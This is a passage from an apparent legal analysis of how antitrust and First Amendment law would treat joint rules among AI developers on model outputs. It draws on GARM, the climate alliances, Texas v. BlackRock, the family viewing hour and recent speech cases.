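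Advertisers fall between these cases because an executive may sincerely dislike racist posts while the company also wants to protect its brand. The agencies are further from Claiborne County, since the FTC says the common floor spared them costly research and negotiation without any risk of losing clients. AI developers would face a similar difficulty. A developer that refuses lucrative requests on principle loses sales to its rivals. If the rivals all agree to refuse too, it can keep to its principle and lose much less business, which a plaintiff could call the economic advantage.

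Developers could reply that they would not expect to profit from an agreement that reduces everyone's sales. That is a fair reply where a rule plainly costs them revenue, and it would help persuade a jury that they were sincere. But *Trial Lawyers* suggests that sincerity would not be a defence if they also gained commercially. Their users are much more safely protected when they cancel their subscriptions together because they object to a company's politics.

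### Whether an exemption would have saved GARM

If Congress had passed an antitrust exemption before 2018 for joint action against harmful online content, the FTC would have had no antitrust case against the exempted conduct. The exemption would have made less difference to X's suit, which failed in the trial court without one, and to the House committee's investigation. The committee could still have investigated GARM and published its e-mails, since Congress may examine lawful conduct. GARM closed because of the allegations and the cost of answering them, and an exemption might not have prevented that.

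GARM's protection would also have depended on the terms of the exemption. Under a clause like the one in the television Act of 1990, GARM could have published its categories, but X would have argued that they resulted in a boycott, which that Act did not protect. The Schiff–Banks bill requires companies to prove their purpose. If it had covered misinformation, GARM would still have faced the same expensive search through its documents, and would then have had to explain the message about Breitbart to a judge.

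The best argument for saving GARM is that advertisers had a problem none of them could solve cheaply alone. Ad auctions ran too fast for a person to check, and a small company had no power to make YouTube or Facebook define terrorism in a usable way. An agency that spent money on careful lists might lose clients to one that bought the cheapest space and hoped nobody would notice where the ads ran.

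This argument supports shared definitions much more than a shared refusal to advertise. A large advertiser that does not want to support terrorists can tell its agency so, and has good commercial reasons to. The floor was least necessary for illegal content, where everyone already agreed, so exempting those categories would have done little harm or good. It was most harmful where people disagreed, as they did about misinformation. Congress would have been wrong to exempt an agreement on misinformation, because agencies that handled half of the market could then have decided together which publishers' mistakes were dishonest.

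AI developers could keep the useful part of GARM's work without the floor. They could agree on a scale for chatbot conversations about politics, with one level for neutral summaries, another for arguments on request and a third for satire of real people. Each developer would publish the levels its model offers, and a school or newspaper could use them to choose a model. Developers could change their own levels without their competitors' consent. This would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, as long as the developers did not also agree that none of them would offer the third level.

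## Climate alliances and the antitrust cases against them

Banks, insurers and fund managers formed climate alliances in the same years that advertisers ran GARM. Like GARM, the alliances had no antitrust exemption. Most have since closed or loosened their rules. A group of states led by Texas also brought an antitrust suit against three of the world's largest fund managers. One has settled, and the case against the other two continues.

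### What the members promised

Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as people emit. Members of three alliances promised to work towards net zero by 2050 across the businesses they insured, lent to or invested in. The fourth, Climate Action 100+, was a group of investors that pressed the largest polluters to cut their emissions and disclose more about them.

| Alliance | Who joined | Notable departures | What became of it |
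|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (2021) | Insurers | Munich Re, Zurich, Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz, March to May 2023 | Stopped requiring targets in July 2023, closed in April 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) | Banks | The six largest US banks, December 2024 to January 2025; HSBC and Barclays, mid-2025 | Loosened its temperature goal in April 2025, closed that October |
| Net Zero Asset Managers (2020) | Fund managers | Vanguard, December 2022; BlackRock, January 2025 | Suspended its work in January 2025, announced a looser commitment that October |
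| Climate Action 100+ (2017) | Investors | JPMorgan's fund business and State Street, February 2024 | Continued with fewer large American members |

These promises carried different legal risks. A mine owner can allege a group boycott if the leading insurers all stop covering coal mines, or if banks stop lending to the mine. A fund manager usually owns part of the mine already, so a plaintiff needs a different legal theory against the manager. The net-zero alliances reduced the risk by letting members choose their own interim targets, but investigators could still call the common deadline and shared rules for setting targets an agreement.

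### Legal risk and political pressure

Antitrust law mattered to the insurers. When Munich Re left the alliance in March 2023, its chief executive said insurers could do very little together worldwide without material antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members to question whether their targets were lawful, and Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz left within two weeks. All four insurers are European, and their governments supported the climate goal, so American politics is at most part of the explanation.

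Climate Action 100+ also created new legal concerns in 2023. It had focused on disclosure until then, but now asked members to press companies to cut emissions. BlackRock said the change raised legal problems, particularly in the United States, and moved its membership to its international business. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independent approach to voting.

Politics explains more about the American banks' departures. Republican attorneys general had been investigating the banks since 2022, but nobody had sued. The banking alliance tightened its rules in spring 2024, when members extended their targets to capital markets work such as arranging bond sales, but the six banks stayed for months afterwards. All six then left within about a month, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration.

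BlackRock's dealings with Texas help to separate the two causes. In 2022 Texas listed the company among firms it accused of boycotting fossil fuels, which restricted their business with the state. BlackRock left the fund managers' alliance in January 2025, and by that August Texas had taken it off the list, according to Claims Journal (2025). Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, describes how the company regained the favour of the state's Republican leaders as it invested in data centres and gas plants. But Texas did not drop its antitrust suit. In their complaint, the states had argued that leaving Climate Action 100+ "does not change the reality" that BlackRock and the others held enough shares to threaten competition.

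Leaving therefore helped BlackRock more politically than legally, because it could not undo what the company had already done as a member. The same was true of Vanguard, which had left almost two years before the states sued. The political and legal pressures are still hard to separate completely, because the officials who could sue a company could often withhold state business from it too. An antitrust exemption would have removed only the threat of an antitrust suit.

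### The theory behind Texas v. BlackRock

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run index funds, which buy shares in most large public companies, so they own parts of many competing companies. Eleven states sued them in November 2024, and two more joined in January 2025. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, the three together owned between 25% and 34% of each of seven American coal producers, and about 8% and 11% of two others.

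The states allege that the three agreed to use these shares to reduce the supply of coal. They joined climate groups that sought lower emissions, repeated that aim in public, and then met coal executives or voted against directors. A coal company can do little to cut the emissions from its coal except mine less of it. The reduced supply raised coal prices, which increased electricity bills and the shareholders' profits.

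The states rely on figures from 2019 to 2022, when the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5% while the producers in the case cut output by 19.2%. In one large western coalfield, those producers' output fell by 18.2% while privately held companies increased theirs by 6.1%. This comparison helps the states because both groups faced the same rise in prices, but the companies may have differed in other ways, such as their costs.

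Two federal laws are at issue. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires the states to prove an agreement, but Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which mostly governs mergers, does not. Section 7 forbids a company from acquiring shares if owning or using them may substantially reduce competition. It exempts investors who buy shares solely as an investment and do not use them to reduce competition.

### The 2025 ruling

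Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed on 1 August 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so he decided only that their account was plausible.

The states had no direct evidence of an agreement. Kernodle accepted that a company that signs a climate group's statement makes a promise to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. But BlackRock and Vanguard joined the fund managers' alliance on the same day, State Street joined a few weeks later, and all three then acted in similar ways. Similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement, so he looked for further signs of one. He called the question "a close call" but found a shared moral motive to fight climate change, a financial motive, and a common effort to make coal companies disclose their plans.

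Kernodle's use of the moral motive is relevant to AI developers. If their executives publicly agree that a danger is grave, perhaps to show good faith, a plaintiff can use those statements as evidence that they also agreed on how to respond. Kernodle added that moral motives, however well intentioned, "are no excuse for antitrust violations".

The fund managers compared the climate groups to ordinary trade associations. In an earlier case, an association licensed its logo for products that met a quality standard, and manufacturers could still sell products without it. Kernodle thought the climate groups were different because they asked members for commitments and pursued goals that threatened a whole industry. On this reasoning, a body that certifies AI models is fairly safe if uncertified models stay on sale, but one whose members pledge not to train models above a certain size is much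 more exposed.

He also allowed a separate claim about information sharing. The fund managers had asked coal companies for forecasts of their emissions, and competitors could use those forecasts to work out how much coal each company planned to produce. AI developers that tell each other when they will train or release their next models would give a plaintiff a similar argument, even if they do so for safety reasons.

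Kernodle read the exception for passive investors narrowly, citing the Supreme Court's decision in the Texas pharmacy case. He wrote that the fund industry should ask Congress if it needed special treatment.

### The fund managers' replies

The three companies deny that they agreed on anything. They argue that the complaint contains no example of any of them telling a coal company to produce less (Insurance Journal, 2025). But the states allege that Vanguard, which never joined Climate Action 100+, met coal executives to tell them it expected lower output. The companies also say that membership of the climate groups did not commit them to any policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). That last claim is harder to accept because the groups' own documents refer to commitments.

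The asset managers' voting records help them more. BlackRock and State Street voted against a few coal directors but never as a bloc, and the directors kept their seats. Vanguard did not vote against any. ESG Dive also reports that BlackRock and State Street opposed several directors who had cut production and often supported directors whose companies produced more, which is odd for investors who wanted less coal. The states can answer that a chief executive may take a large shareholder's objection seriously even if the vote fails.

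The companies dispute causation, saying that coal output rose after 2020. Both sides can be right about the figures, because the pandemic sharply reduced demand in 2020. If, to use invented numbers, the producers dug 100 million tonnes in 2019, 75 million in 2020 and 81 million in 2022, output in 2022 would be 19% below 2019 but 8% above 2020. Kernodle accepted 2019 as a plausible starting point and left the dispute for later. BlackRock also blames a long decline in demand from coal-fired power stations, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. Weaker demand could explain lower output but does not easily explain higher prices.

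Economists disagree about whether shared owners weaken competition. *Asset managers' Big Tobacco moment looms* (May and Vickers, 2025) cites one paper that found airline fares 3 to 11% higher because of common ownership, and another that found no effect on prices across 52 industries. May and Vickers also interviewed Florian Ederer, an economist who thinks the harm is large. He said most of the research concerns companies that compete less hard of their own accord because they share owners. Even if he is right, the research does little to prove that the owners made an agreement.

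### Vanguard's settlement and the case in late 2026

Vanguard settled on 25 February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) requires it to pay the 13 states $29.5 million. For five years, Vanguard may not urge any company held by its American funds to take a particular step to reduce emissions, or threaten to sell shares to influence a company. It must also stay out of any organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets or requires members to make climate commitments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*

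Like the FTC's order against WPP, Vanguard's settlement restricts what the company does alone, although the Sherman Act claims were about an agreement. Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that most of the terms restate what securities regulators already expect of passive investors, and singles out the ban on joining climate groups as notable. If so, Vanguard gave up little besides its climate alliances. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) notes that Vanguard also agreed to supply documents and witnesses for the case against BlackRock and State Street.

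In March those two companies asked the court to remove much of what remained of the suit. Federal law generally gives antitrust damages only to direct buyers, and households buy electricity from utilities, not coal from mines. Only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for such indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). Jarvis's *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (2026) reports that in early November the judge narrowed the suit but let those two states' claims for electricity consumers stand. The two sides are due to keep exchanging evidence through 2027, according to Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025), so a decision on whether an agreement existed is probably far off.

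### The carmakers' deal with California

Companies can also face an antitrust investigation for making a joint promise to a government. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep improving the fuel economy of their cars while the Trump administration was weakening the national standard. The following month, the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had agreed with one another to limit what they sold, because a common standard could leave buyers with fewer large cars that use a lot of fuel.

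The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. John Elias, a career official in the antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. The timing supports his suspicion that the inquiry was politically motivated but does not prove it. The companies had a respectable defence, because each had dealt with a public regulator and customers could still buy from General Motors or Toyota. In August 2020 all four companies signed binding agreements with California, as did Volvo. The inquiry delayed the deal at most, but the companies still had to pay lawyers to answer it.

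### How Europe defines sustainability

European authorities have tried to reassure companies before they cooperate. Their competition law permits a restrictive agreement if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition. Austria amended its cartel law in 2021 so that an agreement meets the consumer condition if it contributes substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The other three conditions still apply. The amendment covers the environment but not wages or animal welfare, and EU law prevails where an agreement affects trade between member states. Companies have made little visible use of the amendment.

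The European Commission's guidelines of June 2023 use a far broader definition, in which sustainability includes climate change, pollution, human rights, living incomes, healthy food and animal welfare. But the guidelines do not exempt an agreement just because it has one of these aims. They mainly favour voluntary common standards that are open to everyone and leave members free to go further. The standard must also either cause no significant rise in price or loss of choice, or involve companies that together hold no more than a fifth of the market. In July 2025 the Commission issued its first guidance letter on a sustainability agreement, which concerned port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together.

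Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took a middle course in its October 2023 guidance, which covers environmental agreements but not broader social aims. The guidance is most lenient on climate change agreements, for which companies may count benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. The authority also offers informal advice. For instance, it has approved a plan for supermarkets to ask their suppliers to set climate targets.

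Critics feared that companies would use green agreements as cover for cartels. No prominent case shows that any of these three measures has had that effect, but few companies have used them, and secret cartels often take years to surface. The fear is realistic. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, through legitimate technical meetings, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers that met to write a safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it.

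The Commission can use a broad definition because an agreement that restricts competition must still pass a test of its effects. That test can be demanding. In a Dutch case from 2013, energy companies planned to jointly close five old coal power stations. The Dutch competition authority estimated that this would cost electricity buyers about €75 million a year and bring benefits of about €30 million, mostly from cleaner air. It counted no benefit from lower carbon emissions because the EU caps total emissions from power stations, so other companies could have used the permits that the closures freed. The authority concluded that the agreement would break competition law.

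### What differs for AI

AI developers that agreed to hold back their models would be in a weaker legal position than the fund managers. Kernodle applied the rule of reason because the fund managers were investors pressing companies in another industry. Developers would be limiting a product they sell themselves, so a court would have less reason to exempt their agreement from the per se rule.

The Dutch calculation also applies to a partial pause. If three developers stop and their customers move to a fourth, much of the danger may move with them, and the public loses competition for little extra safety. A pause that includes every capable developer would do more for safety but leave customers with no alternative.

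The climate goal divided the political parties, and coal states stood to lose jobs and tax revenue from it. Preventing biological weapons has no comparable opposition, so state officials would have little reason to sue over an agreement limited to that. A general slowdown in AI development is more contested because some people doubt the danger and many want the products. Agreements on bias or political content would most closely resemble the climate alliances, since an attorney general could win votes by attacking them.

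State officials would not need federal law to bring an antitrust case. The complaint against the fund managers also relied on the antitrust laws of nine states. An exemption like the television Act of 1990 would have left those claims in place, because that Act suspended only federal antitrust law.

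## Government pressure and First Amendment limits on agreements about AI outputs

Officials who dislike an agreement between companies can challenge it in court, as the coal states did. They can also press companies to make an agreement. The First Amendment stops the government from censoring lawful speech but does not bind private companies, so an official who wants some kind of content removed may find it easier to pressure an industry than to pass a law. Companies can now reply that antitrust law prevents them from agreeing on a common rule. They could no longer give this reply if content coordination were exempt.

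### The family viewing hour

In 1974 two congressional committees pressed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, to act on televised violence and sex. Its chairman, Richard Wiley, thought formal rules would raise serious constitutional problems, so he tried persuasion. Over the next six months he gave three speeches, and he or his staff met the industry five times. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc* (1979), he warned broadcasters that government action might be necessary "whether you like it or whether I like it". He also told the networks' presidents that licence-renewal forms could include questions about violent programmes.

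The president of CBS wanted a rule for the whole industry, and in April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) added one to its television code. The rule barred entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" from the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. CBS moved its comedy *All in the Family* to a later slot. The show's producer sued, as did unions of writers, directors and actors.

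The central issue in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976) was constitutional state action, meaning private conduct that courts attribute to the government, so that the Constitution limits it. Judge Ferguson of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found state action because pressure from the FCC had largely caused the policy, and because the FCC, the networks and the NAB had worked together to override the choices of individual stations. He accepted that a broadcaster may adopt an official's suggestion if it independently thinks the idea is good, but he held that these networks had become surrogates for the government.

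Ferguson held the networks and the NAB liable for any losses the policy had caused the producer, although the government, which had applied the pressure, was immune from damages. He had not yet considered how much, if anything, they owed. He refused to order CBS to move the show back, because a judge would then be choosing the programmes.

The appeals court vacated Ferguson's judgment in 1979 and sent the claims against the government to the FCC, which cleared its former chairman in 1983. The court did not decide whether the networks' conduct was state action. It doubted some of Ferguson's reasoning and observed that people who like the results of such pressure often praise it as leadership. No court tried the plaintiffs' separate antitrust claims. Because it was vacated, Ferguson's ruling binds nobody, but later Supreme Court decisions draw much the same line between a suggestion and a threat.

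Antitrust lawyers use "state action" for a different doctrine, which dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). It shields private conduct from federal antitrust law if a US state has clearly adopted a policy that restricts competition and actively supervises the companies carrying it out. More official involvement strengthens that defence but makes a constitutional challenge more likely to succeed. The antitrust doctrine would not have helped the networks, because the pressure came from a federal agency.

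### The modern rules on persuasion and threats

The basic rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for children and warned that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was informal censorship.

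The Court applied the rule unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. According to the decision, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". But JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024) notes that she may still criticise beliefs forcefully in the hope of persuading others. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line between convincing and coercing as fine. Courts consider the official's power over the company, the wording of the request, and whether the company had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

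Under this rule, a health secretary could tell AI developers that their chatbots give dangerous advice about vaccines and ask them to fix it. The secretary could not tell a company that its pending government contract depended on complying. Most real requests fall between these examples, since a company that needs government approval may interpret any request as a threat.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such pressure is to prove. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users claimed that the Biden administration had coerced platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The platforms had begun to restrict similar posts before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused particular removals or would probably cause more. The Court did not decide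 whether the pressure was lawful.

The parties settled in March 2026. The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) reports that the agreement bars three federal agencies from using threats of punishment to make platforms suppress protected speech. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions, according to the decree as quoted in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* from the Louisiana Attorney General's office.

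The *Missouri v. Biden* consent decree does not protect chatbot outputs, and it is narrower than its supporters suggest. According to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*, it covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts on five platforms, and the agencies can still tell a platform that a post is wrong. The decree lasts ten years, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* calls it permanent.

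Companies have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, but the majority said choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed can be protected expression. A government may not override those choices to create a better balance of opinions.

If courts treat a developer's rules on outputs like a platform's moderation, each developer has a good argument under *Moody* for keeping its own rules. The argument is much weaker for a joint rule. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), newspapers adopted bylaws that let members keep their competitors out of a shared news service. The Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act and held that the First Amendment protects freedom to publish but not "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

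### Whether model outputs are speech

No court has issued a final decision on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling came in a Florida suit against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters. A mother alleged that one of these characters had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The company compared the conversations to those with video game characters, which are protected, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway let the case continue in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, as quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. She ruled early in the case, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

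FIRE, a free-speech group, argues for First Amendment protection. Its *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* compares chatbots to a mushroom guide in an earlier case. Two people who relied on the guide became so ill that they needed liver transplants, but a federal appeals court would not hold the publisher liable for the guide's mistake. The comparison is stronger for a chatbot that supplies information than for an AI agent that acts on a computer, and FIRE acknowledges that the First Amendment may treat these functions differently.

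But on 5 August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that limits personalised social media feeds for children. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he saw the feeds as reflecting users' interests, not as the platforms' own expression. A developer could argue that its chatbot is different because it trains the model to follow policies that the company wrote. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI system to decide what is hateful.

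More decisions are likely. FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. In one, a widow says ChatGPT helped plan the mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

These suits matter for joint rules because they may determine how freely the government can dictate outputs. If the First Amendment does not protect outputs, a legislature could require chatbots to take its side on political questions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* relays a warning that a law could let chatbots recognise only two genders. It also notes that users have their own right to receive information, which might protect them even if a chatbot has no speaker behind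 it. An exemption should therefore not depend on courts agreeing that outputs are speech.

States have started to regulate some outputs directly. California's new SB 1119 will restrict what companion chatbots may say to minors, starting in July 2027. The restrictions cover encouragement of suicide and "excessive praise or flattery". FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* criticises the latter phrase as vague. Developers could reduce their uncertainty by agreeing on what counts as excessive. But if they could not reliably tell who was a minor and therefore applied the shared rule to adults as well, a state law about children would lead to a national standard for everyone.

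### Pressure on AI companies from both directions

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* adds that the requests went back five years and covered work to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget calls the requests subpoenas, but the Benton Institute describes them as letters.

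The White House had asked companies to do that work in its 2023 commitments and welcomed their promise as a safety measure. Within two years, investigators from the other party were examining that promise. The committee conducting the investigation had already published its report on GARM.

Jordan then turned his attention to foreign governments. In November 2025 he subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive about speech rules in places such as the EU, Britain and Brazil, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that his subpoenas covered their dealings with European officials. By then companies had handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

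The Trump administration has also put pressure on AI companies. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" in letters to AI companies and urged them to fight it.

The government can fairly reply that any customer may choose what it buys. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make charities adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS, a condition that affected what they said outside the funded programme. The order is easier to defend if developers can supply a separate version for federal use than if they have to retrain the one model that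 everybody uses, which looks more like pressure on public speech. If the leading developers agreed on a single definition of neutrality to keep their federal contracts, private customers could not buy a leading model that followed a different definition.

In early 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined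 to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

Anthropic set its limits alone, which raises no problem under Section 1. If the leading developers had agreed to insist on the same limits, the department would have had no comparable supplier, much like the city in *Trial Lawyers*. The Schiff–Banks bill might cover part of such an agreement, because an unsupervised weapon could involve loss of control, but the bill does not list surveillance. Some people would welcome a joint refusal to help the government watch its citizens, while others would see it as unelected executives overruling the military. Congress should decide which such refusals to exempt, if any, rather than leave the answer to a vague word like "safety".

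Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will therefore take control of investigations in January, when Jordan loses his chairmanship. Senator Markey joked that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. Their plans include inquiries into how AI companies disclose safety incidents and into the industry's ties to the White House, so companies that cooperated with the administration may be asked next to explain their e-mails.

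Republicans keep the presidency and control of the federal antitrust agencies, but state enforcement will change because Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas, which led the suit against the fund managers. An agreement on contested content would have to satisfy all these officials and their successors.

### Whether an exemption would discriminate by content

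Suppose Congress creates an antitrust exemption for agreements to make chatbots refuse to produce election misinformation, but not for agreements about other speech. The statute would then treat agreements differently based on the subject of the speech they suppress. Courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech based on its content unless the government proves that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

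An exception to a speech restriction can raise a First Amendment problem by favouring some speech over other speech, as in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Federal law bans most automated calls to mobile phones, but in 2015 Congress excepted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls objected that Congress had favoured debt collectors' speech over theirs, and the Supreme Court agreed.

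An antitrust exemption differs from the law in *Barr* in important ways that might persuade a court to treat it differently. The exemption removes a penalty and restricts nobody, so developers could ignore it and users could still say whatever they liked. Antitrust law is also a general rule about commerce, while the law in *Barr* restricted calls, which are a form of speech.

But removing a burden for favoured speech can itself be discrimination. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), Arkansas applied its ordinary sales tax to general magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines. The exemption restricted nobody either, but the Supreme Court struck the scheme down because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable. A judge applying the antitrust exemption for agreements on election misinformation would likewise have to examine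 the speech that the developers had agreed to refuse.

The closest precedent on laws that permit private companies to refuse speech is *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996). Congress had allowed cable companies to keep indecent programmes off channels that they had to lease to outsiders, and off channels reserved for the public. The Supreme Court upheld the permission for leased channels but struck down the one for public channels. It therefore rejected the argument that a law cannot violate the First Amendment if it only permits private companies to act. The justices could not agree on their reasons, so the case is a poor guide to later ones. The law also let each cable company choose separately, so it did less to reduce viewers' alternatives than an exemption for a joint refusal would.

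A challenger would also need standing. A user could point to the agreement and the answer the chatbots no longer give, which is better evidence than the plaintiffs had in *Murthy*. But the user would also have to show that ending the exemption would probably help, which may be hard because each developer might keep the same rule on its own. A company sued over an agreement on speech the statute doesn't list could more easily complain of unequal treatment.

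If a challenger won, the developers would probably lose their protection. In *Barr* the Court removed the exception for debt collectors and left the general ban in place, so the consultants still could not make their calls. The lead opinion said that nobody should be punished for debt-collection calls made while the exception was in force. Developers could hope for similar treatment of their past conduct, but they would have to end the agreement or defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

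The Schiff–Banks bill is much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because most of the risks it covers concern access to models, control over them and damage to infrastructure. Its weapons paragraph could protect an agreement to refuse to provide certain information. A court that treated this as content discrimination would still find a compelling interest in preventing a chemical attack, and a narrow rule against usable instructions would have a good chance of surviving.

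### When official approval becomes censorship

Official review can protect competition, since a government lawyer may notice that a supposed safety rule mainly excludes a rival. But it also connects the government to the rule. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court said that the government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced or very significantly encouraged that decision, and that "mere approval" is not enough. Under that test, an official who reads a proposed agreement and raises no objection does not make the government responsible for it.

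*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) makes approval riskier. Federal regulations allowed but did not require railways to test employees for drugs in some situations. The Court still applied the constitutional limits on searches to these tests, partly because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and shown a strong preference for it. An antitrust exemption also removes a legal barrier. If officials then encouraged developers to adopt a particular output rule and approved its wording, a user could cite *Skinner* to argue that the rule was the government's own.

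This table gives a rough forecast for two joint rules. The weapons rule covers only usable instructions for making nerve gas. The misinformation rule covers false claims about public affairs.

| What officials do | Weapons rule | Misinformation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly recommend it | Lawful persuasion | Lawful persuasion |
| Receive notice of it | Probably still a private rule | Probably still a private rule |
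| Help to write it and approve it | May be government action, but would probably survive | May be government action, and would probably fail |
| Threaten companies that reject it | Lawful only if the government could require the refusal itself | Unconstitutional |

The difference in the third row comes from what the government could do openly. It has a strong case for directly banning usable instructions for nerve gas, so it matters little whether a court attributes the refusal to officials. That case is weaker if the rule also covers ordinary chemistry or the history of chemical warfare. The government usually has no power to ban misinformation directly. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. Officials could not avoid that decision by approving a private rule with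 the same effect. A rule limited to false polling dates would be much safer, as the judge in the California deepfake case suggested.

Official judgments about truth also change. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove claims that Covid-19 was man-made, and it stopped that May as investigators took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. Facebook could reverse its own policy in a day, but under a joint rule that officials had approved, every leading chatbot might have refused to discuss the claim until the companies agreed on a change and the government accepted it.

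Someone harmed by such a rule would probably seek a court order against the officials. Ferguson's ruling that the networks were liable for damages would be hard to repeat, because the Supreme Court refused in 2001 to allow similar constitutional claims against private companies acting for the federal government. The companies would still have to answer demands for documents, since their e-mails would show whether officials had suggested the rule or insisted on it.

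Congress could limit officials to reviewing how a joint rule affects competition. Officials could review the weapons rule without endorsing any view, by asking whether small developers can afford the required filter and whether customers can appeal mistakes. But they could hardly decide whether the misinformation rule was worth the lost competition without first deciding which claims were false.
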